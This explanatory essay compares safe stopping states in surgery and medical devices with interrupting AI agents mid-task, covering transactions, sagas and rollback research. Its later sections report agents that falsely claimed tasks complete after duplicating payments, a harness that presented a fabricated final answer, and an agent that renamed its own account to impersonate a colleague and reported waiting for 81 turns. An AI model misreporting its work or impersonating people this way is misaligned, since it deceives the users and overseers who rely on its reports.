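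The same machine has a sensor on the tube leading to the patient that stops the pump when it detects air, because a large bubble can block the arteries of the brain. If the sensor trips falsely, circulation stops for some seconds, which the patient can tolerate while the operator checks the tube. The stopped pump is a safe state for only a few minutes, but the operator is sitting next to it and can respond quickly.

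Surgeons can safely leave the pump off for longer if they cool the patient. Some repairs to the aorta are possible only when no blood is flowing through it. For these, the team cools the body to about 20 °C, which greatly reduces the brain's need for oxygen, and then deliberately switches off the pump. This usually gives the surgeon 20 to 30 minutes. Cooling and rewarming lengthen the operation, and the cold impairs clotting.

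### When a surgical robot freezes

In most robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and moves instruments that enter the patient through narrow tubes called ports. A wheeled cart beside the table carries the robot's arms, which are attached to the ports. The most widely used system is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive.

When the robot detects a fault, it stops following the surgeon's hands and holds its arms still. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* describes what the team does next. A yellow light on the arm means that the fault is recoverable, so staff follow the on-screen instructions and carry on. A red light means that they have to note the error number and restart the system. If repeated restarts don't clear the fault, they remove the robot and convert to laparoscopy (hand-held instruments through small incisions) or open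 surgery.

A surgical robot that stops should usually hold its arms still, since a limp arm could sag into an organ. But a frozen instrument may be gripping tissue, and the organs around it still move with every breath. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes one test of an experimental surgeon-controlled robot on a live pig in which the instruments froze for 3.7 minutes while the console kept sending commands. A robot that resumes after such a freeze must not jump to wherever the surgeon's hands have moved.

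Designers know in advance what state a frozen robot will be in, and it is easy to reach. How long that state stays safe depends on the patient, and the robot does not measure the patient's bleeding.

### Getting the robot out

According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, staff cannot drive the robot's cart away while even one arm is still attached to a port tube. They may need a hexagonal key to open an instrument's jaws by hand, and a manual lever to move the cart if the power has failed. *Robotic-Assisted Vascular Surgery* notes that some newer robots also lock their instruments when somebody removes the camera. The lock prevents blind movements inside the patient, but it can also trap the instruments when a surgeon urgently needs to reach a bleeding vessel.

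Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people who work with surgical robots in ten countries how to remove one in an emergency. They distinguished two cases:

- In a controlled removal, there is time to follow a sequence. The team straightens the instruments, releases them from the tissue and takes them out before detaching the arms.
- In an uncontrolled removal, the patient's heart or breathing is failing or the team cannot control the bleeding. The instruments come out immediately, and a trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has scrubbed.

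All 40 panel members who voted on the point agreed that a robot arm pressing on a bleeding vessel should stay in place until something else controls the bleeding. The panel agreed least, at 83%, on whether the surgeon should stop operating as soon as the decision to remove the robot is made, even if the bleeding continues.

The panel voted on individual steps but not on their order, which the researchers arranged afterwards. A third of its members had never been through an emergency removal, and only 28 of the 52 worked in units with a formal protocol for one.

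The international standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, covers their basic safety and "essential performance", meaning clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. IEC published it in 2019 and issued a draft revision in 2026. It supplements the general standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1, which requires equipment to stay acceptably safe after any single fault and to have a way to release the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown or power cut. The hexagonal key and the lever serve this purpose. A robot that cannot finish the operation can still meet the release requirement if the team can remove it from the patient and continue by other means.

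### Ten thousand reports

The largest body of evidence on these failures comes from *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues, 2016). The researchers wrote software to search 2.9 million reports of device problems held by the US Food and Drug Administration, pick out those on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, and extract what had happened from the written descriptions. They checked the results by hand and found 10,624 events. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the same period.

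| Outcome | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Team restarted the system | 334 | 3.1% |
| Team converted to another method | 780 | 7.3% |
| Team rescheduled the procedure | 270 | 2.5% |

The last three rows overlap because some teams tried a restart before giving up. Together they cover 1,104 interrupted procedures, or 10.4% of the reports.

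Many of the interruptions began when the robot detected a fault and went into its safety state. These "system errors" made up only 5% of the reports, but 62% of them ended in conversion. The reporters classed 23 of the 536 events as injuries and one as a death. This suggests that a stopped robot seldom leads to disaster when a full surgical team is standing by. However, the reports do not show how many of the stops were false trips or whether a stop caused any of the harm.

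In one case, harm built up after an electronic part failed and caused an unrecoverable error. The surgeon chose to have the camera operated by hand instead of switching to another surgical method. The operation took a very long time, the gas that holds the abdomen open leaked away, and the patient was injured.

Faults that staff found before the procedure began were much less disruptive. Of these 1,019 faults, only 22 led to rescheduling or conversion.

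The counts are not failure rates, because the database omits problems that nobody reported. Manufacturers must report serious events by law, and they and their distributors sent in about 98% of the reports, while the other 2% were voluntary. The 780 conversions amount to about one in 2,200 procedures, but in studies by individual hospitals, equipment failure led to conversion in an average of 0.9% of procedures, or about one in 110. The database also mixes harm from robots with the ordinary risks of surgery. In a review of 86 deaths, Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reporters had attributed half to such risks, and many reports gave almost no detail.

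Newer figures cover single types of operation. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* found malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with another system, the Senhance. For hip replacements, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 US reports from 2017 to 2021, and more than half of the events were hardware failures during the operation. A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats the 2000–2013 data as the most comprehensive available. Those data describe older machines and far fewer operations than are done now. Intuitive counted about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025 alone.

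### Robots that operate by themselves

Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to the January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. In *SRT-H*, however, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University, report that a da Vinci robot carried out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body. It succeeded on all of them without human intervention, according to the paper.

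The surgical robot uses two AI models. Every three seconds, one uses the camera images to choose the next step or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The other turns that instruction into movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that the robot corrected its own mistakes and paused automatically so that people could load new clips or change its tools.

Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%. The test also could not show how an interruption would affect a patient, because an organ on a bench does not bleed. The robot could pause at any point and the tissue would be in the same condition a minute later.

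Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a two-armed robot on recordings of surgeons' hand movements and used it to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The robot completed three of four operations, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control. A protective program that monitors joint limits stopped the arm before the AI could move it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

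The AI worked under several safeguards. The robot would stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its port, and no instrument strayed more than 0.84 mm under the AI's control. The robot could cut with electric current only after five checks passed, including two requests in a row and a closed jaw on the cutting instrument. A surgeon also told the AI which phase of the operation it was in, because the AI's own estimate matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time.

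When choosing between versions of the program, Yee and colleagues found that safety scores alone could mislead, because a program that does nothing never pushes an instrument too far. One version broke the port limit in only 6% of simulated runs but never closed the jaws on tissue. They therefore chose the version that got furthest through the procedure without breaking the limit.

In both projects, people covered what the robot could not do, and in the rabbit operations a surgeon was the fallback. That works as long as surgeons keep their skills. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, points out that trainees build their confidence on the routine steps that robots may take over first. A surgeon who rarely operates by hand could, like flight 447's pilots, have to take over suddenly at a difficult moment.

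### A shock that restarts the heart

An implantable defibrillator tries to restore the heart's normal rhythm when it fails. It sits under the skin of the chest and measures the heart's electrical signals, usually through a wire inside the heart. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. The patient faints within seconds and, without treatment, usually dies within minutes. The device charges and delivers a shock, which briefly stops the heart's electrical activity so that its natural pacemaker can take over again.

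An implanted defibrillator acts automatically for the same reason as the F-16's ground-collision system, because doing nothing is almost certain to be fatal. It can give a false shock when a harmless fast rhythm looks like a dangerous one, or when a broken wire produces electrical noise. A false shock is painful, can leave patients frightened of the next one, and very occasionally causes a dangerous rhythm.

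The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested how readily the devices should act in 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. In one group, the device responded after 2.5 seconds to a heart rate of 170 beats a minute or more. In another, it responded only from 200 beats a minute. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of the first group received treatment they did not need, compared with 4% of the second. Most of this unneeded treatment was fast pacing, a milder treatment that many devices try before a shock. In a third group, whose devices waited up to a minute before responding, 5% received treatment they did not need.

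Deaths were also lower in the group with the 200-beat threshold, at 3.2% compared with 6.6%. Reducing deaths was not the trial's main aim, so this result is less certain than the fall in unnecessary treatment, but it gives no sign that waiting for a faster rhythm increased deaths. The threshold formula covers a single choice between acting and holding off, but a defibrillator can measure again a few seconds later, and many fast rhythms end by themselves in that time.

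False shocks still occur. In the PRAETORIAN trial, published in 2020, 7.3% of patients with a wire inside the heart had at least one false shock within four years, compared with 9.7% of patients whose device was entirely outside the heart.

Surgery can trigger a false shock from an implanted defibrillator, because the current that surgeons use to cut and seal tissue may register as fibrillation. Staff can suspend shocks by reprogramming the device or, on many models, by placing a magnet over it. The patient then has no automatic protection, so the team keeps an external defibrillator ready and turns the implanted one back on afterwards.

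### Stopping halfway on purpose

Surgeons treating severe injuries can stop an operation before the repair is complete. A patient who loses a lot of blood becomes cold, and the blood turns acidic and stops clotting properly. Each of these problems worsens the others, and a long operation worsens all three, so the patient may die while the surgeon is still reconnecting the bowel.

In damage-control surgery, the surgeon therefore does only what is urgent:

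1. The surgeon stops the major bleeding, often by packing the abdomen with cloth pads, and closes holes in the bowel so that its contents cannot leak.
2. The surgeon covers the abdomen with a temporary closure.
3. Intensive-care staff warm the patient, give blood and correct the clotting.
4. The surgeon returns, usually a day or more later, to remove the packs and complete the repairs.

This adds a stopping point to the operation, much as programmers can build them into long software tasks. The earliest evidence for it was striking but came from only 31 patients. *Predictive factors of mortality in damage control surgery for abdominal trauma* recounts the 1983 report by Stone and colleagues, in which 93% of patients died when surgeons completed every repair at once, compared with 35% when surgeons packed the abdomen and stopped.

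Rotondo and colleagues named the method in *'Damage control'* (1993), borrowing the navy's term for keeping a damaged ship afloat. They reviewed the records of 46 patients with gunshot or stab wounds to the abdomen who had needed more than ten units of blood. The most severely injured patients had damage to a major blood vessel and at least two organs. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

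| Patients | Survived after complete repair | Survived after damage control |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 12 of 22 (55%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| The 22 worst injured | 1 of 9 (11%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| The other 24 | 11 of 13 (85%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

The study became famous for the middle row. Outcomes were almost the same across all the patients, and among the less badly injured, those who had damage control did much worse. Surgeons chose the treatment, so they may have used damage control on patients who were already failing. The same problem affects the middle row, where a few different choices could have changed the result.

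Later research has not settled whether damage control surgery improves survival. *Variation in use of damage control laparotomy for trauma by trauma centers* reports that systematic reviews found too little evidence that it does. Across 12 leading American trauma centres, surgeons used it on 33% to 83% of patients who needed urgent abdominal surgery. Death rates did not differ significantly between the centres, but the risk of complications did. *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* still recommends damage control for patients in shock who are bleeding and clotting poorly, and complete repair for those without these signs.

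The surgeon has to stop while the patient can still recover. Some hospitals decide in advance what should trigger stopping, such as a body temperature below 35 °C or a blood pH below 7.3. One study in the review *Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions* found lower survival among patients whose surgeons departed substantially from such a protocol. This is consistent with stopping early being better, although surgeons may have departed from the protocol more often in hopeless cases.

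Stopping at the resting point means the patient needs at least one more operation and faces the risks of an open abdomen, such as infection, bowel leaks and hernias. Of 98 damage-control patients in *Physiology dictated treatment after severe trauma*, 73 had their repairs completed in the second operation, typically two days after the first. Another 12 were still not ready and had a second temporary operation, and three of those 12 needed four operations in all.

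The patient also depends on intensive care throughout the pause. *Outcomes of damage control laparotomy after trauma in low and middle-income countries* gives typical death rates of 10% to 25% in rich countries, where hospitals have ample blood supplies and intensive-care beds. Many hospitals in poorer countries are short of both. A surgeon there can pack a wound just as quickly, but may not have an intensive-care bed for the patient afterwards.

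## What is left behind when an AI agent is stopped halfway?

When an AI agent is stopped halfway through a task, the only full list of what it has done may be in the stopped program. In surgery, by contrast, the team knows which repairs are missing if the surgeon stops halfway.

The agent's language model writes a request, such as an order to charge a card, and the program around it passes the request to the right service. The service's reply goes back to the model, which then writes the next request. A crash, an exhausted usage limit, a safety filter or a person pressing "stop" can each break this loop. The result depends on three things that people easily confuse:

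- The model process holds the conversation so far and the plan. Anyone with access to the computer can halt it in a moment.
- The working files are the documents, code and notes that the agent is editing. They stay as they were at the moment of the stop, possibly half changed.
- The outside world includes bank balances, other companies' records and messages that people have already read. Halting the model process leaves all of it as it is.

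*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information an agent has gathered from the changes it has made to its surroundings. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save an agent's progress so it can restart after a failure. Some save only the conversation and the list of finished steps, others save the working files, and others save an entire virtual computer. Even restoring a perfect copy of the computer does not reverse changes the agent made outside it, such as a change to a bank balance.

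### A half-moved account

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move her phone account to a new provider. The agent charges her card $90 for the new plan, closes the old account, and then opens the new one.

| Last step completed | Money | Phone service | What somebody must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing paid | Old account works | Nothing |
| Card charged | $90 paid | Old account works | Finish the move or refund the $90 |
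| Old account closed | $90 paid | None | Open the new account or reopen the old one, quickly |
| New account opened | $90 paid | New account works | Nothing |

Stopping the agent is harmless only before the first step or after the last. If it stops after the second step, it has halted exactly as its operator wanted, in a state that is known and easy to reach. But that state is not safe for the customer, who cannot make a call or receive the login codes that her bank sends by text.

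The harm from a false trip therefore changes as the task goes on. Suppose that missing a real danger would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that a needless stop causes 1 unit before the first step but 200 once the old account has closed. The probability of danger needed to justify a stop then rises from 0.1% to about 17% under the threshold formula.

Restarting the agent can make matters worse. If it has only its original instructions, it charges the card a second time, then tries to close an account that no longer exists and gets an error. If it stops because of the error, the customer has paid $180 and still has no phone.

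### Where aborting is safe

Database designers dealt with half-finished work decades ago. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as an atomic group of actions, meaning that either all of them take effect or none do. The PostgreSQL database manual gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob, which changes both customers' balances and the totals of their bank branches. If the computer fails partway through, none of the changes affect the database.

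One way to do this is to keep a log of the old values. After a crash, the system reads the log and restores any values that an unfinished transaction had changed.

If the phone account's three steps were entries in a single database, aborting would meet all four conditions for a safe state. The database would return to its state before the transaction began, which is known in advance. The log makes that state reachable from any step. The state lasts, because nothing in the database gets worse while people investigate. It is also safe for others, because other users never see the intermediate states. An operator could stop the work at any moment, even for a bad reason, and lose only the time needed to redo it.

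### Waiting for a coordinator

The card, the old account and the new account belong to different companies with separate databases. The classic method for a transaction across several databases is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out as follows:

1. A coordinating program asks every participant to prepare.
2. A participant that can do its part gets ready and replies that it is prepared. Until then, it may still abort by itself.
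3. If every participant is prepared, the coordinator tells them all to commit. If one aborts or takes too long to answer, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

If the coordinator crashes after all three companies reply that they are prepared, the old provider is "in doubt" and has to wait. It cannot close the account, because the coordinator may have decided to abort, and it cannot cancel the closure, because the coordinator may have told the payment company to go ahead just before crashing.

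Waiting keeps the records consistent, but according to Oracle's *Managing Distributed Transactions*, the waiting database also keeps the affected records locked, so other users' work may fail. The database normally finishes the transaction automatically once the fault is repaired. An administrator can force a decision during a long outage, but a wrong guess leaves inconsistencies that are hard to trace and that people have to correct by hand. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* describes transaction participants that make this guess automatically because they cannot wait indefinitely.

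Oracle also shows how to make a wrong guess less harmful. In its example, a transaction adds an employee's record to one database and deletes it from another. Oracle advises administrators to keep the addition and cancel the deletion, so that the worst result is two copies of the record rather than none. The phone agent could have applied the same principle by opening the new account before closing the old one. A stop in between would then have left the customer with two working accounts.

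Gray and Lamport propose using several coordinators, any majority of which can finish the job, so with five, two can fail. But they also cite a theorem showing that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can both keep the participants consistent and guarantee a decision when even one of them may fail.

AI agents face a more basic obstacle, because many outside services do not offer a "prepare" step. A shop's payment service, for example, may accept only a request to charge. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that databases in doubt about an outcome eventually settle it by running a recovery procedure. An outside service runs no such procedure for the agent, so if its reply gets lost, the outcome stays unknown until the service offers a way to check.

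The agent then has three options, and each can be wrong. If it repeats the payment, the customer may pay twice. If it carries on as though the payment had worked, the bill may stay unpaid. If it sends a refund to be safe, it may refund money the customer never paid.

### Why checking first is not enough

The obvious precaution is to look up recent charges and repeat the payment only if it is missing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. The leading models were told to do everything exactly once. They duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when a lookup could show that the first request had succeeded, but in 56% when the request was still on its way and the lookup showed nothing. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

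Better models cannot solve this by checking more carefully, and Li proves why. Suppose an agent always repeats a lost payment within a time T, and new payments take a time λ to appear in the lookup. Now suppose the payment was not lost but arrives after a delay δ, where

δ > T + λ

Until the agent repeats the payment, every lookup returns the same result as if the payment had been lost. The agent therefore repeats it, the original arrives later, and the customer pays twice. If T is ten minutes and λ is two, a 15-minute delay in the original payment is enough to cause this.

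An agent that knows the longest possible delay can wait that long, plus λ, and then check. But few services publish this limit, and waiting has its own drawbacks. In Li's tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour per episode left more duplicates than using a contract under which services recognise repeated requests by a reference number.

### Actions that no log can undo

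Gray classified database actions by how an abort must handle them. Some, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. "Protected" actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone from the log. "Real" actions cannot be undone, even by restoring the database record. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

A database system can delay a real-world action until the rest of the transaction is certain to go through, but an agent often can't wait because it needs the action's result to choose its next step. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent negotiating for a customer has to send an offer to learn how the other side will react.

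Several groups have recently classified agents' actions much as Gray did. Their schemes differ in detail, but most of their distinctions fit into three classes.

| Class | What remains after the best available repair | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Erasable | Nothing | Clearing a draft, unticking a box on a form before sending it |
| Compensable | A cost, a delay or a trace | Refunding a payment, cancelling a booking for a fee |
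| Irreversible | Most or all of the harm | Revealing a secret, deleting the only copy of an archive |

*Task-State Governance* (2026), which supplies some of these examples, warns against an undo button that gives people an "illusion of complete reversibility". It proposes a display that marks the steps a rollback cannot repair.

The class depends on circumstances as well as on the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

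- Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent must already have the right to put that state back, without needing another person.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change.

Refunding a $90 charge does not fully undo it, because the payment company and the customer have both seen the charge. The customer may also have missed another payment while the money was gone. Deleting a public post does not fully undo it either, since people who read it may remember it.

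Restoring an earlier state can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer make later changes, and then undid the program's edit. Putting back the saved copy restored the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the changes preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but did not resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent created also deletes any rows other people have added since.

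Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 333 in the mildest class, which covers tools that only read information. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes any tool meant to send content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, he agreed with 75 and rated another 67 as harder to reverse than the draft had. Still, irreversible actions appear common among the tools that change anything.

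An agent usually cannot look up which class a tool belongs to. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to services. The standard lets a tool's supplier add hints, such as whether the tool only reads or may destroy something. But it has no complete way to express whether an action can be compensated, or how to find out if the action happened.

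They also describe a trip that goes wrong even though no single tool is at fault. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent aborts the trip. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer has paid €900 for a cancelled trip. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose treating a series of steps like this as one unit that takes effect only after checks, but their rollback covers only recoverable effects.

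### When waiting does harm

An agent's surroundings keep changing after it is halted. The new phone provider's $90 offer may expire at midnight. The old provider may keep a cancelled number for some weeks and then give it to somebody else. Closing the account would then change from compensable to irreversible, even though the agent had done nothing in between.

Some of the states a stopped agent leaves behind resolve themselves over time. If the agent has only placed an unpaid hold on a hotel room, the hold lapses and the customer owes nothing. But she also loses the room, which matters if the other hotels in town are full.

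Security work is especially sensitive to being stopped halfway. Suppose an agent is replacing a leaked password on ten servers and halts after four. The other six still accept the leaked password, and programs that already use the new one cannot connect to them. Wu and colleagues describe a less visible case, in which an agent obtains a new access key for a cloud service but fails before recording the key's identifier. After a restart, it obtains a second key and uses that, leaving the first one valid but untracked.

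### How a rollback can fail

When a task is interrupted, operators often return the agent to its last saved state and let it continue. Wu and colleagues identified five ways this can go wrong even if the saved copy is perfect. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems (1,735 runs), restored each run to a randomly chosen save and checked what happened.

| What goes wrong | Example | Runs affected |
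|---|---|---|
| The save leaves out part of the agent's own state | The notes record that a file passed its check, but the crash has replaced the file with an unchecked one | 1,166 (67%) |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The notes date from after a repair and the files from before it | 489 (28%) |
| The outside world has changed since the save | A saved mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 198 (11%) |
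| A repeated step turns out differently | A random choice of tests misses a fault that the first choice found | 1,174 (68%) |
| The save does not record something the agent did outside | A payment has gone through but still looks unpaid in the notes | 40 (2%) |

These figures count every run in which the mismatch involved something that could change the task's outcome, whether or not it did any damage. The second phone charge belongs in the last row, which is small mainly because few of the benchmark tasks used outside services. An agent that pays bills all day would run into this problem far more often.

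Saving more of the computer prevented only some of these failures. E2B, which saves a whole virtual computer, had none of the failures in the first two rows, but it still had the other three types because these involve the outside world or steps that do not repeat exactly.

Changing the order of the steps does not solve the problem either. An agent can charge a card and then record the charge, or record it first and then charge the card. If the agent fails between the two steps and restarts, the first order leads to a second charge and the second order to no charge at all. Wu and colleagues built 96 small tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and made each one fail between the two steps. After a restart, 90 tasks went wrong with the action first and 93 with the record first. Failures would rarely hit that exact moment in ordinary use, so these are not everyday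 rates.

### Half-finished work on record

Public notices about interrupted agents can include very little about what the agents left behind. On 18 October 2026, the software company Notion announced that some requests to its agents were stopping before completion and that it was investigating the scope. The notice, copied in Pingoru's *Some Notion Agent requests may stop before completion* (2026), did not mention whether the agents had left customers with half-edited pages or half-sent messages. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of businesses had reversed an agent's action, but that figure does not separate interrupted work from ordinary mistakes.

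Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that the model provider's safety filter had cut short 26 of 58 runs in one public collection of benchmark logs. The filter rejected a request from the agent coordinating the others, which then crashed. In 25 of the 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. People who later labelled the failures blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs.

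The filter is an automatic protection, and refusing a request is a reasonable safe state for the model provider. The program around the agents had no safe state for a refusal, so it presented unfinished work as finished. These agents only answered questions, so the worst result was a wrong answer. A similar program managing the phone account might have told the customer that her move was complete.

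Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for some information. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, which stopped the useless waiting but left the task unfinished and the account under the wrong name in the company's records.

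In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often agents cause harm when they try to recover from their own failures. Each agent had written a block of code that crashed after some of its changes had taken effect, which leaves the same kind of half-finished work as stopping an agent from outside. Of 143 such cases that could be judged, 30 led to a harmful recovery. In 20 the agent repeated something it had already done, in four it deleted something it should have kept, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. All 30 problems remained at the end of the run.

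The rate was about 25% after adjusting for how the cases were sampled, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. It may not apply to other work, because almost all the cases came from one simulated shopping service. Models released before 2025 did harm in 30% of cases and newer models in 15%, but most of the cases for newer models came from a single small model. Some of the wrong orders might have happened even without a crash.

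A simple check for repeated requests would have caught many of the duplicates but hardly any of the deletions and new mistakes. Returning the agent to an earlier state has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the logs of 95 failed runs. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

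## Can safe stopping points be built into an agent's work?

Operators can make an agent safer to stop if they prepare stopping points before it starts, much as damage-control surgeons plan where to break off an operation. Agent researchers have given this little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving the information and only 27 with any kind of rollback.

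Those 27 cover three jobs of very different difficulty: restoring the agent's own memory, unwinding a half-finished series of steps, and reversing something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment. Work on the third is even rarer. The benchmarks that Ding and colleagues discuss, in which agents operate simulated apps, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

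Programmers have four main methods, which they can combine. They can pair each step with an action that offsets it, put the steps in a safer order, hold back outside effects until the work has passed its checks, or save copies to return to.

### A way back from every step

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a method for transactions that run too long to keep records locked. A saga splits the work into steps T₁, T₂, … Tₙ that take effect immediately, and pairs each one with a compensating action C₁, C₂, … Cₙ. If step j fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

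T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

For the phone account, a refund compensates for the charge, and reopening the old account compensates for closing it. If the new provider then refuses to open an account, the program reopens the old one and refunds the $90. The customer has no phone service until the old account reopens, and loses it permanently if the old provider refuses to reopen the account.

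The program needs its own record for this, because the agent's conversation may disappear in a crash. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) lists what the record should contain: each step's inputs and results, the action that reverses the step, what that action requires, and which steps depend on which. For example, a booking reference belongs in the record because nobody can cancel the booking without it.

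The formula assumes that the failed step had no effect. If the payment service charges the card but its reply gets lost, the program finds no completed step to reverse, and the customer still pays $90 for a move that never began.

Compensating actions can fail too. If each one works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a rollback that needs ten of them will fully succeed only about 82% of the time. Nearly one such rollback in five would leave at least one step not undone.

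### Testing the way back

Chang and Geng illustrate their system, SagaLLM, with a trip to Berlin and Cologne in which every flight, hotel and train booking has a matching cancellation. They tested the system on four scheduling problems instead, in which it had to repair a timetable and no real booking was at stake. In one, a father's flight to a family dinner arrives three hours late. A language model working alone produced a new plan that left the turkey unattended in the oven and served dinner half an hour late. SagaLLM stores everyone's position and the original constraints, and has separate small agents check each new plan against them. Chang and Geng report the tests as case studies and give no success rates or running costs.

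*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that wraps an existing agent and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it. If that doesn't work, RAC looks for another tool that can do the job, and as a last resort it undoes everything in the log, starting with the latest step. It then adds to the agent's conversation an account of what happened, so the agent can decide what to do next without working out the repair itself.

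In a customer-service benchmark, RAC succeeded on 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the same kind of agent without it. Declining a task and leaving no mess could also count as success, so SagaLLM scored 100% on the telecom tasks but fully completed only 2% of them, while RAC completed 99%.

Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. Each cell below gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

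| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight bookings are the closest match to the phone account, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that have already gone through. RAC did best with the weaker model, but every system failed every run with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues attribute such drops to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they give no reason to expect a better model alone to solve the problem.

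RAC can take its compensating actions from a developer's list or from labels on the tools, and otherwise uses a language model to work them out. In the flight-booking runs, it used the language model. RAC carried out 15 compensating actions on this task, although a clean run needs only two cancellations. Perera and colleagues did not repeat the task with a hand-written list, so the results do not show how much of the trouble came from badly chosen compensations.

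An agent that keeps changing its plan can also compensate far too often. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown task without the usual limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. With real bookings, each cancellation could have incurred a fee. Perera and colleagues repaired SagaLLM themselves because the published code failed, so their results may differ from what Chang and Geng would have obtained.

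RAC's main result is that it uses 1.5 to 8 times less time and text processing than recovery by a language model on complex problems, but the savings vary by task. On the flight bookings, RAC took less than half as long as SagaLLM but processed twice as much text.

### Closing the old account last

The phone agent originally closed the old account before opening the new one. Swapping these two steps removes the dangerous state.

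| Last step completed | Phone service | Way back | What a stop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old account works | None needed | Halt |
| Card charged | Old account works | Refund the $90 | Halt, and refund if nobody resumes soon |
| New account opened | Both accounts work | Close the new account, then refund | Halt, and decide before the next bill |
| Old account closed | New account works | Reopen the old account, if the provider agrees | Finish any remaining steps |

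The customer now has a working phone in every row, and at worst a long wait means she pays for two accounts. Turning back is also safer, because a saga undoes the steps in reverse order and so reopens the old account before it closes the new one. In the original order, a full reversal would close the new account first and leave her without a phone until the old one reopened.

Closing the old account is the pivot, the programmers' term for the step after which finishing is safer than turning back. Each earlier step needs a compensating action, and the program must be able to repeat any later step, such as sending the customer's new details to her bank, until it succeeds. The pivot resembles V1 on a take-off run, although an agent usually has more time to decide.

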